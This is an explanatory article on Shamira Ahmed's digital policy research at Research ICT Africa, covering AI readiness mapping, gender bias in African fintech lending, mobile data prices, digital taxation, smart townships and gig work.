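# Shamira Ahmed's work at Research ICT Africa on AI and digital policy

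## Ahmed, Research ICT Africa and the mapping of AI policy

Shamira Ahmed is an economist in South Africa who works on digital policy, meaning the rules, prices, taxes and public programmes that shape how people get and use phones, the internet and, more recently, artificial intelligence. In 2020 and 2021 she was a senior researcher at Research ICT Africa (RIA), a non-profit institute in Cape Town that studies digital policy and regulation across Africa. There she repeatedly asked who gains from digital services in economies that are already very unequal, and what governments should do about it. Part of her work was for a team project on AI policy, which RIA ran with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC).

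According to Research ICT Africa's *Welcoming Shamira Ahmed* (2020), Ahmed took two degrees at the University of Johannesburg, first in economics and econometrics and then in international trade and finance, followed by a master's in international and development economics at the Australian National University. She joined the institute in February 2020 from South Africa's Department of Trade and Industry, where she was an assistant director. Earlier, she had worked as a research executive at a multinational market research firm, according to *Shamira Ahmed*, her profile at Krutham, a Johannesburg research company.

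RIA hired her to work with its pricing team on markets, competition and prices, and put her in charge of its projects on the platform economy, digital work, online trade and the taxation of digital goods. Her job description did not include AI, but a later profile from IÖW, a German institute for ecological economics, lists it alongside urbanisation and "datafication", which means turning more and more of daily life into data. So she came to AI through markets and trade, which may be why her only solo paper from these years is about AI in financial technology.

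She later founded the Data Economy Policy Hub, a South African think tank, and is its executive director. In World Science Forum's *Shamira Ahmed*, she names economic regulation of the data-driven economy and AI for sustainable development among its fields. LAS Art Foundation's *Shamira Ahmed* also lists her fellowships at the Internet Society in 2023 and the European University Institute in 2024, and her contribution to the African Union's Data Policy Framework.

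### Research ICT Africa and its surveys

Research ICT Africa publishes its research openly and takes commissions from organisations including the World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union. It has given technical help to the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa, so it sometimes advises the authorities whose policies it studies. IDRC and the Swedish development agency Sida are long-standing donors. *Research ICT Africa*, an entry in the think-tank directory On Think Tanks, dates the institute to 2009, though its surveys go back to 2004.

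Alison Gillwald founded Research ICT Africa and was running it when she and Ahmed wrote together. Pria Chetty succeeded her as executive director on 1 July 2025, and Gillwald stayed on as a Distinguished Fellow, according to Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025). Gillwald had been a regulator before she was a researcher. President Mandela appointed her to the founding council of South Africa's telecommunications authority, which carried out the 1996 law that opened the mobile market, according to Research ICT Africa's *Alison Gillwald*.

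The institute is best known for After Access, its surveys of how people in African countries get and use phones, the internet and digital services. The surveys are meant to address a weakness in the usual statistics, which mostly cover the supply side, meaning the networks, prices and rules that operators and governments provide. An operator can count active SIM cards, but one person may carry several, and a coverage map doesn't show who can afford a phone. After Access uses door-to-door surveys to measure the demand side, which is what people own, can pay for and know how to use.

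The sampling runs in steps, which the documentation of Research ICT Africa's *RIA ICT Access Survey 2017-2018* (2020) sets out:

1. Researchers divide a country's census map into urban and rural enumeration areas, the small districts that census-takers work through.
2. They draw areas at random from each group, giving areas with more people a proportionally higher chance.
3. In every area drawn they list all households and all businesses.
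4. They pick 20 households and 10 businesses at random from those lists.
5. In each household they pick one person at random from everyone aged 15 or over, counting visitors who are staying the night.

Each answer is then weighted by the inverse of the respondent's chance of selection. A respondent who had a 1 in 5,000 chance of entering the sample stands for 5,000 people, and the weighted answers add up to a national estimate. The public dataset covers nine countries. The main report on the round, *After Access 2018* (Gillwald and Mothobi, 2019), also includes Rwanda, for a total of ten countries and 13,644 households and individuals.

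In Rwanda, fourth-generation mobile networks covered 95% of the population, yet only 9% of people used the internet. The gap between men and women was 62%, which must be a relative figure, since fewer than one Rwandan in ten was online. Of the ten countries, only South Africa had more than half its people online. Across the survey, 23% of those offline said they could not afford a device and 16% lacked the skills, so building more towers would have done little for either group.

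Gillwald and Mothobi drew on such results for their account of digital inequality, which runs through much of the institute's later work. They use the term to mean unequal ability to get, afford, use and benefit from digital technology, both among people who are already online and between them and everyone else. Someone who buys a little data each week to read messages is connected, but benefits far less than someone who runs a business online. Gillwald and Mothobi therefore describe a paradox in which digital inequality grows as more people connect. The survey firmly supports the claim that differences in income, schooling and location reappear online. It is harder to establish from a single round that connection makes those differences larger, and Gillwald and Mothobi qualify that claim with "arguably".

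The surveys had a more basic limit for anyone studying AI in 2020, because they had no dedicated set of questions on it. Later rounds added questions on platform work and digital identity, but Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) reports that the first dedicated set on AI came only with the 2026 round in Kenya and Rwanda. That round asks how often people use AI, what they use it for, how competent they feel with it and how they think it affects jobs. When Ahmed and her colleagues began to write about AI, they had good national figures on who owned a smartphone but nothing comparable on who used AI or was subject to it.

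### The AI4D mapping project

RIA's AI4D (Artificial Intelligence for Development) mapping project, which was meant to fill part of this gap, ran from January 2020 to June 2021. In December 2020, IDRC and Sida launched a separate, much larger programme under the same name, worth 20 million Canadian dollars over four years. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* lists RIA among the think tanks that programme later funded.

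*AI in Africa Policy Project*, a project brief by Sey, Govan-Vassen and colleagues, opened by asking how ready Africa was to adopt beneficial AI and what readiness meant there. AI readiness is the extent to which a country has the infrastructure, data, skills and institutions to use AI and to govern it. By the usual measures, Africa's readiness was poor. Citing the consultancy Oxford Insights, the brief counted two African countries with an AI strategy, Kenya and Tunisia. More than half had no privacy or data protection law, and only five had ratified the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data. Sey, Govan-Vassen and colleagues also objected that multinational companies and their foundations were driving the discussion of AI ethics and using it to promote self-regulation.

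Readiness is hard to measure, however. In January 2021, a colleague on the same project named Kenya and Mauritius as countries with strategies, and for Kenya he cited a government task force on blockchain and AI. The published rankings have more serious problems. Some rely on proxy indicators and others contain little African data, as Araba Sey and Oarabile Mudongo pointed out in their paper for the project. A later comparison, *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa*, similarly finds that African states score too low because the source data leave out laws and incentives they have introduced.

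Research ICT Africa's *AI in Africa Policy (AI4D)* describes the method as a combination of "a rights and political economy perspective". The rights part concerns the legal rules that protect people when a state or company uses AI on them. It includes data governance, the rules and institutions that decide who may collect, share and use data, and how they must protect it. The institute wanted to go beyond compliance with privacy law to what it calls data justice, which includes fairness in how data represent people and in who benefits from their use. The political economy part covers power and money in the dealings between states, companies and citizens, especially where a private firm delivers a public service. The researchers first searched for AI initiatives across the continent and then studied a few closely.

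The plan listed six themes, including automated decision-making and digital inequality. The final technical report, *Mapping policy and capacity for artificial intelligence for development in Africa* (Sey, Razzano and colleagues, 2021), covers four: digital and biometric identity, video surveillance, skills and the workforce, and AI in financial technology. Ahmed studied AI in financial technology from a gender perspective, and the work on the other three themes also took gender into account.

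### What the team found on surveillance, identity and skills

In each of these themes, it was often unexpectedly hard to tell how much AI was involved.

Video surveillance was the extreme case. Mudongo (2021), in *Africa's Expansion of AI Surveillance*, mapped 14 countries and found facial recognition in eight, "smart city" or "safe city" schemes in seven and smart policing in six. Governments seldom disclosed what they had bought. Mudongo could not say whether the police command centres that gather and analyse camera data used algorithms to predict crime. Legal protections were easier to document, and they were weak. At the time, Namibia and Rwanda had no data protection law, and Kenya and Uganda were not yet enforcing theirs.

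These counts are preliminary. Mudongo presented the mapping as incomplete, and the institute released his longer report on the theme as a draft. He expected adoption to speed up because vendors were pushing it, which seems right in retrospect. At least 11 African governments have spent more than two billion US dollars on Chinese-built surveillance systems that use AI, according to *AI*, a CIVICUS interview with Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited a study of these systems.

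Razzano's (2021) discussion of identity in *AI4D* examines one private product from Ghana and one from South Africa. Ghana's BACE-API is facial recognition software trained to identify African faces so that firms can verify customers remotely. Its promoters presented it as a tool for development, but Razzano doubted that it could do much against financial exclusion, since better face-matching doesn't address the structural causes. South Africa's GovChat is a messaging platform between citizens and government. One version collected national identity numbers to help process emergency relief grants. Razzano described the use of AI to interpret messages as only "apparently" part of the product.

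Both are functional identity systems, which serve one sector or purpose, unlike foundational systems such as a national population register. A government that regulates only its own register will miss the private systems where AI is being introduced. Razzano found that private firms' secrecy made specific harms very hard to identify. She recommended socio-economic risk assessments before and after such a system goes into use, with data governance rules in place first.

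Of the papers, *Case Studies on AI Skills Capacity-building and AI in Workforce Development* (Sey and Mudongo, 2021) deals most directly with who gains. Its first case is the Africa AI Accelerator in Ghana, which gives young companies technical training, mentors and start-up money. The accelerator had produced 11 start-ups, which Sey and Mudongo thought very few given the national shortage of skills. It was part of a government initiative to improve public services but did not try to produce AI for them. Sey and Mudongo expected it to attract fairly well-off founders who would build for well-off customers, as had happened with computers and mobile phones, and they suspected that university teaching would do more in the long run. Their forecast rests on a single cohort, though the precedent they cite is a good one.

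The second case is Harambee, a South African organisation that matches young people with jobs. Its algorithms searched for suitable candidates using features such as location, schooling and household size. Apartheid planners deliberately put marginalised people far from work and good schools, and many of their descendants still live there, so a system that learns from past hiring may give lower scores to the people Harambee is meant to help. Sey and Mudongo present this as a risk they had not observed. Harambee had used machine learning mainly in test cases, had set up an ethics council to check its algorithms, and was adding measures of learning ability and experience to rely less on the earlier features.

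### Who wrote what

Ahmed wrote none of those three papers. She is credited on the AI4D project's final technical report with Araba Sey, Gabriella Razzano and Andrew Rens. She also wrote the project's financial technology paper alone, and a short brief on gender and AI data with Sey.

Ahmed and Gillwald have written together on townships and digital taxation, and on platform work with two other authors. Sey, Naila Govan-Vassen, Gillwald and Alex Comninos wrote the project brief that sets out the questions on AI readiness, so the institute's work on that subject should not be credited to Ahmed and Gillwald as a pair. Both women contributed to the African Union's Data Policy Framework, Gillwald as leader of RIA's technical assistance to the African Union Commission.

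Shamira Ahmed shares a surname with Abdiaziz Ahmed, an economist and doctoral student at the University of Cape Town who was a part-time research fellow on After Access, according to Research ICT Africa's *Abdiaziz Abdikadir Ahmed*. Abdiaziz is the Ahmed credited as an author alongside Gillwald on the institute's *GDC submission* to the United Nations.

Africa Portal's *Shamira Ahmed*, a page in an online library of African policy research, lists seven of her RIA publications. With the technical report added, the sequence runs as follows:

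- 28 August 2020: *Smart Townships will Build Smarter Cities*, with Gillwald
- 30 October 2020: *An African Perspective on Gender and Artificial Intelligence Needs African Data and Research*, with Sey
- 30 November 2020: *Multifaceted Challenges of Digital Taxation in Africa*, with Gillwald
- 30 March 2021: *COVID-19 Exposes the Contradictions of Social Media Taxes in Africa*, with Govan-Vassen and Tapiwa Chinembiri
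- 21 June 2021: *A Gender Perspective on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the African Fintech Ecosystem*, alone
- 30 June 2021: *Mapping policy and capacity for artificial intelligence for development in Africa*, with Sey, Razzano and Rens
- 26 July 2021: *Navigating COVID-19: Africa Women and Digital Financial Access in South Africa and Nigeria*, with Chinembiri
- 8 December 2021: *Future of Work in the Global South (FOWIGS): Digital Labour, New Opportunities and Challenges*, with Chinembiri, Mpho Moyo and Gillwald

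## Gender, data and AI in African finance

Ahmed first wrote about AI in *An African perspective on gender and artificial intelligence needs African data* (Sey and Ahmed, 2020), a short policy brief on missing data. Sey and Ahmed explain that algorithms learn patterns from the data developers give them, and that most datasets have historically left out women and other marginalised groups. Africa also has little gender-disaggregated data (figures reported separately for women and men) on internet access, digital skills and participation in the digital economy, and little research on what keeps women out of technical careers. African governments nevertheless faced pressure to adopt AI quickly, partly to recover from the pandemic. Sey and Ahmed conclude that AI designed without knowledge of African conditions, as imported systems often are, could widen existing inequalities between women and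 men or create new ones.

They recommend that African policymakers who are considering AI do three things at the same time:

- make it possible to collect gender-disaggregated data on the delivery, use and outcomes of AI and other technology
- support research that anticipates how AI will affect men and women from different walks of life
- assess critically whether data and research from abroad are relevant locally

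The premise about missing data is fairly well supported. The EQUALS Research Coalition, co-founded by the International Telecommunication Union, later counted what African countries publish on 11 indicators of digital access, skills and leadership. It found that 24% of countries had at most one figure broken down by sex, according to Data2X's *Lack of data on ICT access, skills, and leadership*. Tredger (2022), in *Gender inequality in ICT is unknown quantity in Africa*, reported that the continent had among the lowest levels of such data in the world. Still, the remaining countries had at least two figures, and Research ICT Africa's own surveys supplied several for the countries they covered.

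Sey and Ahmed, however, treat two kinds of data as one. Governments use household surveys to find out how many women own phones. A credit model is trained on a lender's records of who applied, who got a loan and who repaid, and better household surveys would not change those records. The first recommendation partly connects the two, because figures on the outcomes of AI would show whether a lender's system turns down more women than men.

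### The fintech study

Eight months later, in *A Gender perspective on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed (2021) studied the problem in a single industry, financial technology (fintech), in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana. The study was part of the AI4D project. She asked what opportunities and exclusions AI creates there, and how it affects gender equality in each part of the industry. She combined desk research and country case studies with semi-structured interviews of executives, engineers, product developers, regulators and AI practitioners. The paper includes anonymous quotations but doesn't give the number of interviews, so readers can't tell whether a quotation reflects a common view or one person's.

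Ahmed treats fintech as an ecosystem of five linked groups, and she found women at a disadvantage in all of them. Most start-up founders were men, and in South Africa most were white men. The shortage of women among technology developers began at school and university, and one interviewee said their firm would like to hire women but too few studied computing. Women customers were generally less likely than men to have an account or a smartphone. They were also less likely to take up new financial products, many of which did not meet their needs. At established banks, the few women in top jobs mostly ran human resources, marketing or corporate governance. In government, few women led central banks or sat on boards of financial regulators.

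She argues that these gaps reinforce one another because men start the firms and design the products, which gives women less reason to use them. *A gender perspective on the use of artificial intelligence*, Research ICT Africa's summary of the paper, blames "tech bro culture" for keeping women out of the industry and limiting the products aimed at them.

Ahmed searched LinkedIn and the company database Crunchbase to count the start-ups that used AI and the women who held senior posts at them. Her figures are for May 2021, and she gives them as ranges.

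| | South Africa | Nigeria | Kenya | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fintech start-ups | 200–250 | 200–250 | 50–100 | 0–50 |
| Start-ups using AI | 15–20 | 20–25 | 10–15 | 5–10 |
| Women founders or top executives at AI users | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–10 | 1–5 |
| Women in senior data or engineering posts at AI users | 0 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0 |

In total, 50 to 70 of the 450 to 650 start-ups used AI, or roughly one in ten. The count covers only firms with public information about their AI, so it misses firms that use AI without publicizing it and may include some that exaggerate their use. Ahmed did not count the men in the same posts, so the table doesn't show women's share of them. But the numbers of women are very small, particularly in the technical jobs.

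Ahmed acknowledges that she used a binary definition of gender. She also warns against generalising from her interviewees' opinions, because AI experts were hard to find and most of the people she interviewed were men. Her five groups leave out mobile network operators and large technology companies. This matters most in Kenya, where the operator Safaricom runs M-Pesa, the country's dominant mobile money service. Her table shows 86% of Kenyan men and 78% of women with a "bank account", but this must include mobile money, because a chart in the same paper shows only 56% for accounts at financial institutions. Kenyan women therefore gained much of their access to finance through a type of company outside her framework.

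### How a lender can disadvantage women without recording sex

The most concrete harm Ahmed discusses is an unfair refusal of credit. Suppose a Nigerian lender, hoping to be fair, deletes the column recording each borrower's sex from its past loan data and then trains a model on the rest. In that data, people with an account repaid more often, so the model rejects applicants without one. In Ahmed's table, 47% of Nigerian men and 28% of women have an account. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and own accounts at those rates, 470 men and 280 women pass this rule. Women pass at about 60% of the men's rate, even though the model was never given anyone's sex.

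Having an account is a proxy here, a variable that carries some of the information the lender deleted. Owning a smartphone would be another, since 26% of Nigerian men and 19% of Nigerian women had one. A proxy can also perpetuate old discrimination. Ahmed notes that women in some countries still have trouble opening an account in their maiden name or without their husband, so lacking an account may reflect how a bank treated a woman rather than how reliably she would repay.

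With a single rule, the lender could at least tell a rejected applicant to open an account. When a model combines hundreds of signals, even its developers may not be able to tell which signals decided the case. The applicant then doesn't know what to change, and if the model did discriminate, she has little evidence to support a challenge.

A lower pass rate for women does not by itself prove bias, because people with accounts may repay more often. The lender would need to know whether the women it rejected would have repaid as reliably as the men it accepted. It can't learn this from its ordinary records, because they contain no repayment data for rejected applicants and it has discarded the information on sex. It could lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects, record their sex separately for checking, and compare repayment. This is a practical reason to want the outcome data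 that Sey and Ahmed called for.

A lending model should be compared with the loan officer it replaces. Ahmed points out that women entrepreneurs often face bias from loan officers, and that AI could counteract this bias if deployed responsibly. She also suggests that a company could train a model on its past hiring in a test environment to expose bias against a group. AI could reduce discrimination or spread it, depending on how a lender builds and checks the model.

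### Does AI amplify the bias?

Ahmed nevertheless concludes that AI in these ecosystems is likely to "learn existing behaviour and amplify these biases". Her findings support only part of this. She documents unequal access and unequal workforces in all four countries, but she did not examine any lender's model or compare approval rates before and after a lender introduced one. She also reports that AI was still rare, and that the start-ups using it mostly did so for chatbots, identity checks, anti-money-laundering checks and other repetitive office work. Fewer used it to decide on loans.

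Ahmed's conclusion is best read as a plausible forecast. The evidence that AI magnifies bias comes from research on richer economies, some of it on quite different systems such as commercial face-analysis software. That research is good reason for concern, but it doesn't establish what happened in African lending. "Amplify" is also a stronger claim than "repeat". If loan officers had approved women at 60% of the men's rate and a model did the same, the model would have repeated the inequality without amplifying it.

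AI has since become much more common in Kenyan lending. The Central Bank of Kenya (2025) surveyed AI in the banking sector and found that half of lenders used it. According to Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders*, 65% of those lenders used it to score credit risk. That is about a third of all lenders. TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* gives separate figures of 80% for digital credit providers, 75% for microfinance banks and 45% for commercial banks. These must be shares of the lenders that already use AI, since all three are well above a third.

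The same survey supports Ahmed's worry about refusals that nobody can explain. Most Kenyan banks could not fully explain how their models reach decisions, according to Mwanaspoti's *Most Kenyan banks AI-immature despite adoption, survey shows*, and 67% of the institutions were still at an early stage with the technology. These figures don't compare how often women and men get loans, or at what price, so they don't show whether AI amplifies bias. The 2026 After Access round, for which Research ICT Africa had finished its Kenyan fieldwork by June 2026, won't fill this gap either. It covers AI that people use themselves, and a borrower may not know that a model scored her application.

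### Data prices and gender gaps

In July 2021 Ahmed turned from AI to the phones and connections that digital finance depends on. *Navigating COVID-19* (Ahmed and Chinembiri, 2021) compares South Africa and Nigeria, beginning with competition among mobile operators. It uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500, the benchmark for a highly concentrated market. Nigeria scored 2,803 and South Africa 3,495. Yet the largest operator in each country had less than 45% of the market, below the 60% at which Ahmed and Chinembiri say regulators usually consider intervening.

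A gigabyte of mobile data cost $6.09 in South Africa and $2.63 in Nigeria at the end of 2020. Ahmed and Chinembiri describe the South African price as "almost double" the Nigerian one, but it was 2.3 times as high. They attribute the higher price to inefficiencies in the South African market. They may be right, but comparing two countries can't separate the effect of weak competition from differences in wages, spectrum or running costs. Lower prices also did not close the gender gap in internet use, which was far wider in Nigeria.

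In March 2020, South Africa's Competition Commission made the two dominant operators, MTN and Vodacom, cut their data prices. According to *Digital Africa post the Pandemic*, Research ICT Africa's later report on South Africa, the cuts removed a competitive advantage of smaller, newer rivals. Cheaper data in the short run may therefore have made it harder for those rivals to challenge the leaders.

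Ahmed and Chinembiri put the gender gap in Nigerian internet access at 60%. In the 2018 survey, 37% of men and 20% of women were online, and the 60% is the difference of 17 percentage points divided by the mean of the two rates, 28.5%. Dividing by the men's rate instead shows that Nigerian women were 46% less likely than men to be online. ITWeb (2026) reports a figure of this second kind from the mobile industry association GSMA, which found that women in low- and middle-income countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Comparing the 60% with that 12% would exaggerate how far Nigeria is from the average for those countries.

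Some figures also differ between Ahmed's two papers, although both cite the same surveys. The share of South African men with a smartphone is 60% in the fintech paper and 50% in the brief. The share of women is 43% in both, so the gender gap, calculated by the brief's method, is either 33% or 15%. The share of South African women using mobile money is 25% in the fintech paper and 19% in the brief. The brief also puts mobile phone ownership in South Africa at 72% overall but 83% among men and 85% among women, which is impossible because the overall rate must fall between the other two. Errors of this size could account for the smaller South African gaps, though not for the Nigerian internet gap.

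Ahmed and Chinembiri's main argument is that opening accounts for poor women will not by itself transform their lives, because income, digital skills, identity documents and social norms also determine who benefits. This argument does not depend on exact percentages. They call for better data broken down by gender, more research capacity in government and policy that departments plan together.

### What later surveys found

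Newer After Access results show that the four fintech countries have developed differently. The table gives the gender gap in internet access from AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), a set of Research ICT Africa slides for an internet governance school. The slides slightly revise the brief's 2018 gaps.

| | 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 36% | 16% | 2% |
| Kenya | 60% | 36% | 23% |
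| Ghana | 91% | 41% | 27% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 59% | 54% |

Research ICT Africa's *Bridging the gender digital divide* gives internet access as 40% for Nigerian men and 23% for women. The relative gap has narrowed slightly since 2018 because both rates rose by three points, but the difference is still 17 points. In Kenya, access rose from 30% to 56% among men and from 21% to 44% among women between 2018 and 2022, according to *After Access 2022-2023, Digital Africa Post the Pandemic* by Ndung'u, Abdiaziz Ahmed and colleagues (2025). The relative gap narrowed there too, but the difference grew from 9 points to 12. South Africa has almost closed its gap in access, but men who are online still use the internet for a wider range of purposes than women do, including work and financial services.

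Access to accounts has improved faster than access to the internet, at least in Kenya. By 2022, 93% of Kenyan men and 91% of women had a bank or mobile money account, up from 83% and 72% four years earlier. But only 53% of men and 40% of women owned a smartphone. A lender that scores people on smartphone data would therefore have less information about women, even though nearly all of them now have accounts. Ahmed feared this kind of bias, but the measure in her 2018 figures, account ownership, would no longer reveal it.

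Kenya is not typical of the region. Research ICT Africa's *Comparative report on financial inclusion in Africa*, which covers seven countries in 2022 and 2023, credits mobile money with helping to close gender gaps. World Bank data for 2024 are less encouraging. Across Sub-Saharan Africa, 52% of women and 64% of men had a financial account, according to FinDev Gateway's *Financial Inclusion in Sub-Saharan Africa*. GSMA's *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled* reports that the gender gap in mobile money accounts was 25%, five points wider than in 2021, though it had narrowed in about two thirds of the 29 countries surveyed.

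### Missing data in AI readiness scores

Rankings of countries' readiness for AI have a missing-data problem much like the one Sey and Ahmed described. Kadijatou Diallo and colleagues examined the 2022 Oxford Insights index in *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa*, a 2025 journal article. One of the index's 39 indicators is for open data, and its source covers only 23 of the African Union's 55 members. Countries without a figure receive a zero, so missing data can look like poor performance. If a country scored 60 and 50 on two equally weighted indicators and had no data for a third, its average would be 55 if the third were left out but about 37 if it were counted as zero.

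Some of the errors favor African countries. Mauritius ranked first on the continent, but Diallo and colleagues found weaknesses in its data regulation that its score did not reflect. Researchers can even disagree about whether a country has an AI strategy. Ahmed's colleagues on the project credited Kenya with one, but she did not.

Even complete national data would not show the gap between men and women, which Ahmed most wanted to know about. An index that recorded Nigeria's internet access in 2018 as 30% would give the country the same score whether men and women were equally likely to be online or, as the survey found, 37% of men and 20% of women were. Kiden (2020) examined gender and readiness together in a separate working paper for the institute, *Gender and artificial intelligence readiness in Africa*. Reporting the main indicators by sex would be a modest change wherever survey data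 exist, and would help governments see when a country that looks ready for AI in finance is ready mainly for men.

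## Taxation, townships and platform work

While Ahmed was studying AI in finance, she wrote three pieces with Gillwald, on tax, cities and platform work. In all three, they argue that poor people bear too much of the cost of digital services or get too little of the benefit, and that governments can change this.

### Taxes on users

*Multifaceted challenges of digital taxation in Africa* (Ahmed and Gillwald, 2020) compares charging people to use social media or mobile money with taxing the global companies that earn money from them. Several African governments had chosen to charge users. Ahmed and Gillwald thought this counterproductive because it hits the poor hardest and works against the same governments' plans to get everyone online.

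Uganda is the clearest case. From July 2018 it charged 200 shillings, about five US cents, for each day someone used social media or many internet messaging and calling apps, according to the Web Foundation's *How some African governments are keeping millions of citizens offline* (2018). A daily user paid about 6,000 shillings a month, which is 6% of a monthly income of 100,000 shillings but 0.6% of an income of a million. The levy was regressive because it took a larger share of income from poorer people.

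In Research ICT Africa's *COVID-19 exposes the contradictions of social media taxes in Africa* (2021), Ahmed, Tapiwa Chinembiri and Naila Govan-Vassen explain why excise duties suit tobacco better than messaging. Smokers mostly keep buying when the price rises, so the revenue is dependable, and smoking is harmful, so it is no loss if some people quit. Neither is true of messaging, and during the pandemic governments were even sending health advice through apps they taxed. Ahmed and her co-authors also see the taxes as arguably a form of censorship, because repressive governments imposed most of them and the heaviest internet users were often young critics.

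Their economic reasoning is stronger than their evidence. Of the four countries in their table, only Uganda charged people a daily fee to use social media. Cameroon's charge applied to app downloads, Tanzania's was a licence fee for online publishers, and Zambia had not implemented its planned levy on internet calls. They also report that Uganda's taxes reduced internet use and tax revenue, but they cite a regulator's report for the third quarter of 2018, when the levy had just begun.

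Uganda replaced the daily levy with a 12% duty on internet data in July 2021. The tax still falls on users, though heavy users now pay more than light ones. Ahmed, Chinembiri and Govan-Vassen recommended taxing cheap smartphones at a lower rate than expensive ones. South Africa moved closer to this in April 2025, when it stopped charging its 9% luxury duty on phones that cost less than R2,500.

### Taxing the platforms

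Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. Rukundo, a lawyer who worked for Uganda's revenue authority, points out that these rules were designed for bricks-and-mortar businesses, whereas a digital multinational can operate with only a web presence.

Suppose a platform earns $10 million a year from advertisers in Kenya, a quarter of it profit. A local firm with the same profit would owe $750,000 at a company tax rate of 30%, but the platform owes nothing if it has no establishment in Kenya. Opening a small marketing office might not change much, because the parent company could pay the office a modest fee and record the advertising profit elsewhere.

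When Ahmed and Gillwald wrote, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, was negotiating a tax reform with a wider group of governments. According to ICTD (2023), a research centre on tax and development, the reform has two parts. Pillar One covers which countries may tax a multinational and how much of its profit each may tax. Pillar Two sets a global minimum rate so that countries stop undercutting one another.

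Ahmed and Gillwald acknowledged the reform's shortcomings but saw two reasons for African members to take part. These members could use the talks to argue that corporate tax avoidance does disproportionate damage in Africa, and the revenue could pay for infrastructure and social protection.

Under the terms governments agreed in 2021, Pillar One would cover only companies with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%. The countries where their customers live would share the right to tax a quarter of the profit above that margin. In the example, the platform's profit above 10% of revenue is $1.5 million, so Kenya could tax $375,000 and would collect $112,500. If Kenya instead taxed the platform's local revenue at 1.5%, its rate on digital services from 2021 to 2024, it would collect $150,000 without waiting for a treaty. At these rates, Pillar One would raise more than the revenue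 tax only from platforms with profit margins above 30%.

African countries also had little influence on the design. Only 22 belonged to the negotiating group in February 2019, and few took part in its technical working parties, according to the Global Solutions Initiative. Research ICT Africa's *Digital tax negotiations under the AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol*, a later brief on African trade talks, warns that the minimum-tax rules may mainly benefit developed countries. One reason is that a company's home country can often collect the missing tax when the low-tax country does not.

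Gillwald returned to the subject without Ahmed in Research ICT Africa's *Digital taxation* (2022), written with Raymond Onuoha. They propose that a country should gain the right to tax a foreign firm once local customers' payments to the firm pass a threshold. They still favour engagement with the OECD, and suggest this could bring African countries at least 15% from platforms with no physical presence there. This seems to confuse the two pillars. The 15% minimum applies to profits in places where a company has a subsidiary or branch, so it gives no new taxing right to a country where the company has neither. Onuoha and Gillwald are more convincing when they warn that platforms may pass the cost of national digital services taxes on to their customers, so that users bear part of a tax on companies.

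Pillar One has since stalled. Governments missed their June 2024 target for signing its treaty, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States, where many of the largest platforms are based. Several African governments have introduced their own taxes. In December 2024, Kenya replaced its 1.5% tax with one on foreign firms that have a "significant economic presence" there. National measures had become common by November 2025, when the West African Tax Administration Forum co-published *The Taxation of the Digital Economy in Practice* (Quiñones, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025), a study of how they work.

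African governments also led a push for a United Nations tax convention, which negotiators are due to finish in 2027. Isaacs and Isa (2026), in *Taxation of the Digitalized Economy*, find that the national, OECD and UN approaches all have limitations for developing countries, and want African countries to coordinate. The revenue that Ahmed and Gillwald hoped for from Pillar One has not arrived. Their other reason for engaging, that African governments could make themselves heard, seems to have held up better, though governments did so largely by moving the argument to the UN.

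### Townships before smart cities

Townships are urban areas that South Africa's apartheid governments set aside for people who were not white, and many are still poor. In *Smart Townships will Build Smarter Cities* (2020), Ahmed and Gillwald object to "smart city" plans that start with the technology. According to an abstract on Africa Portal that appears to be theirs, a city is smart only when everyone who lives there is online and has better access to work, transport and public services, and poorly planned schemes deepen segregation and the unfair distribution of public money. The abstract recommends that national government direct the work, because many smaller municipalities lack the capacity.

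Gillwald, then head of Research ICT Africa, later explained why the usual order of investment favours the rich. Suppliers put sensors, cameras and fast networks where they expect the best commercial return, in business districts and affluent suburbs that already have public services and private security. If officials went by need instead, they would start in informal settlements, where sensors could detect fires and monitor sanitation. The argument depends on how much each investment adds, and a fire sensor probably prevents more harm among tightly packed shacks than in a suburb where most houses already have alarms.

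Figures from Wits University put internet access below 25% in Cape Town townships such as Khayelitsha and Gugulethu, and above 80% in suburbs such as Rondebosch. Free Wi-Fi has not closed this gap. Lourie (2025), in *Townships need to have a place in the digital economy*, says the data allowances at township hotspots are too small for anyone to develop an app. Meanwhile, according to BusinessTech's *What South Africa’s new multi-billion smart city with its own international airport*, work on the new Lanseria Smart City, with its conference facilities and luxury hotel, began in October 2024 with a R320 million water treatment plant.

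None of this shows that a township should fund sensors before housing or clean water. Gillwald's list of technologies to redirect also includes CCTV with facial recognition. Residents may well want better security, but Mudongo had found that legal protection against such systems was weak. Moving the cameras to informal settlements could put the poorest residents under more surveillance before they get many other services.

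### The focus groups

Ahmed, Chinembiri and colleagues (2021), in *Future of Work in the global South (FOWIGS)*, studied platforms where customers order through an app and workers do the job in person. They held six focus groups with 59 people in all.

| | Cape Town | Johannesburg |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing drivers | 8 | 12 |
| Delivery drivers | 11 | 12 |
| Domestic workers | 8 | 8 |

The researchers used snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. This is practical for reaching workers who aren't on any public register, but people who know each other may share the same grievances. The methods annex also refers to 150 interview transcripts but doesn't explain how they relate to the six groups.

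Most participants had been unhappy in earlier jobs and joined for the income, and some valued choosing their hours. Many said their earnings had since fallen and they stayed because they had few alternatives. One Uber Eats driver in Johannesburg remembered getting at least R50 an order, plus about R400 a day for being online. By 2021 an order paid R12 to R15, so he would have needed around 30 orders just to replace the R400. A Cape Town driver said it took more than 12 hours to earn a satisfactory day's pay. Drivers also complained that they learned of customer discounts and fees only after a trip, sometimes when they had already lost money on it.

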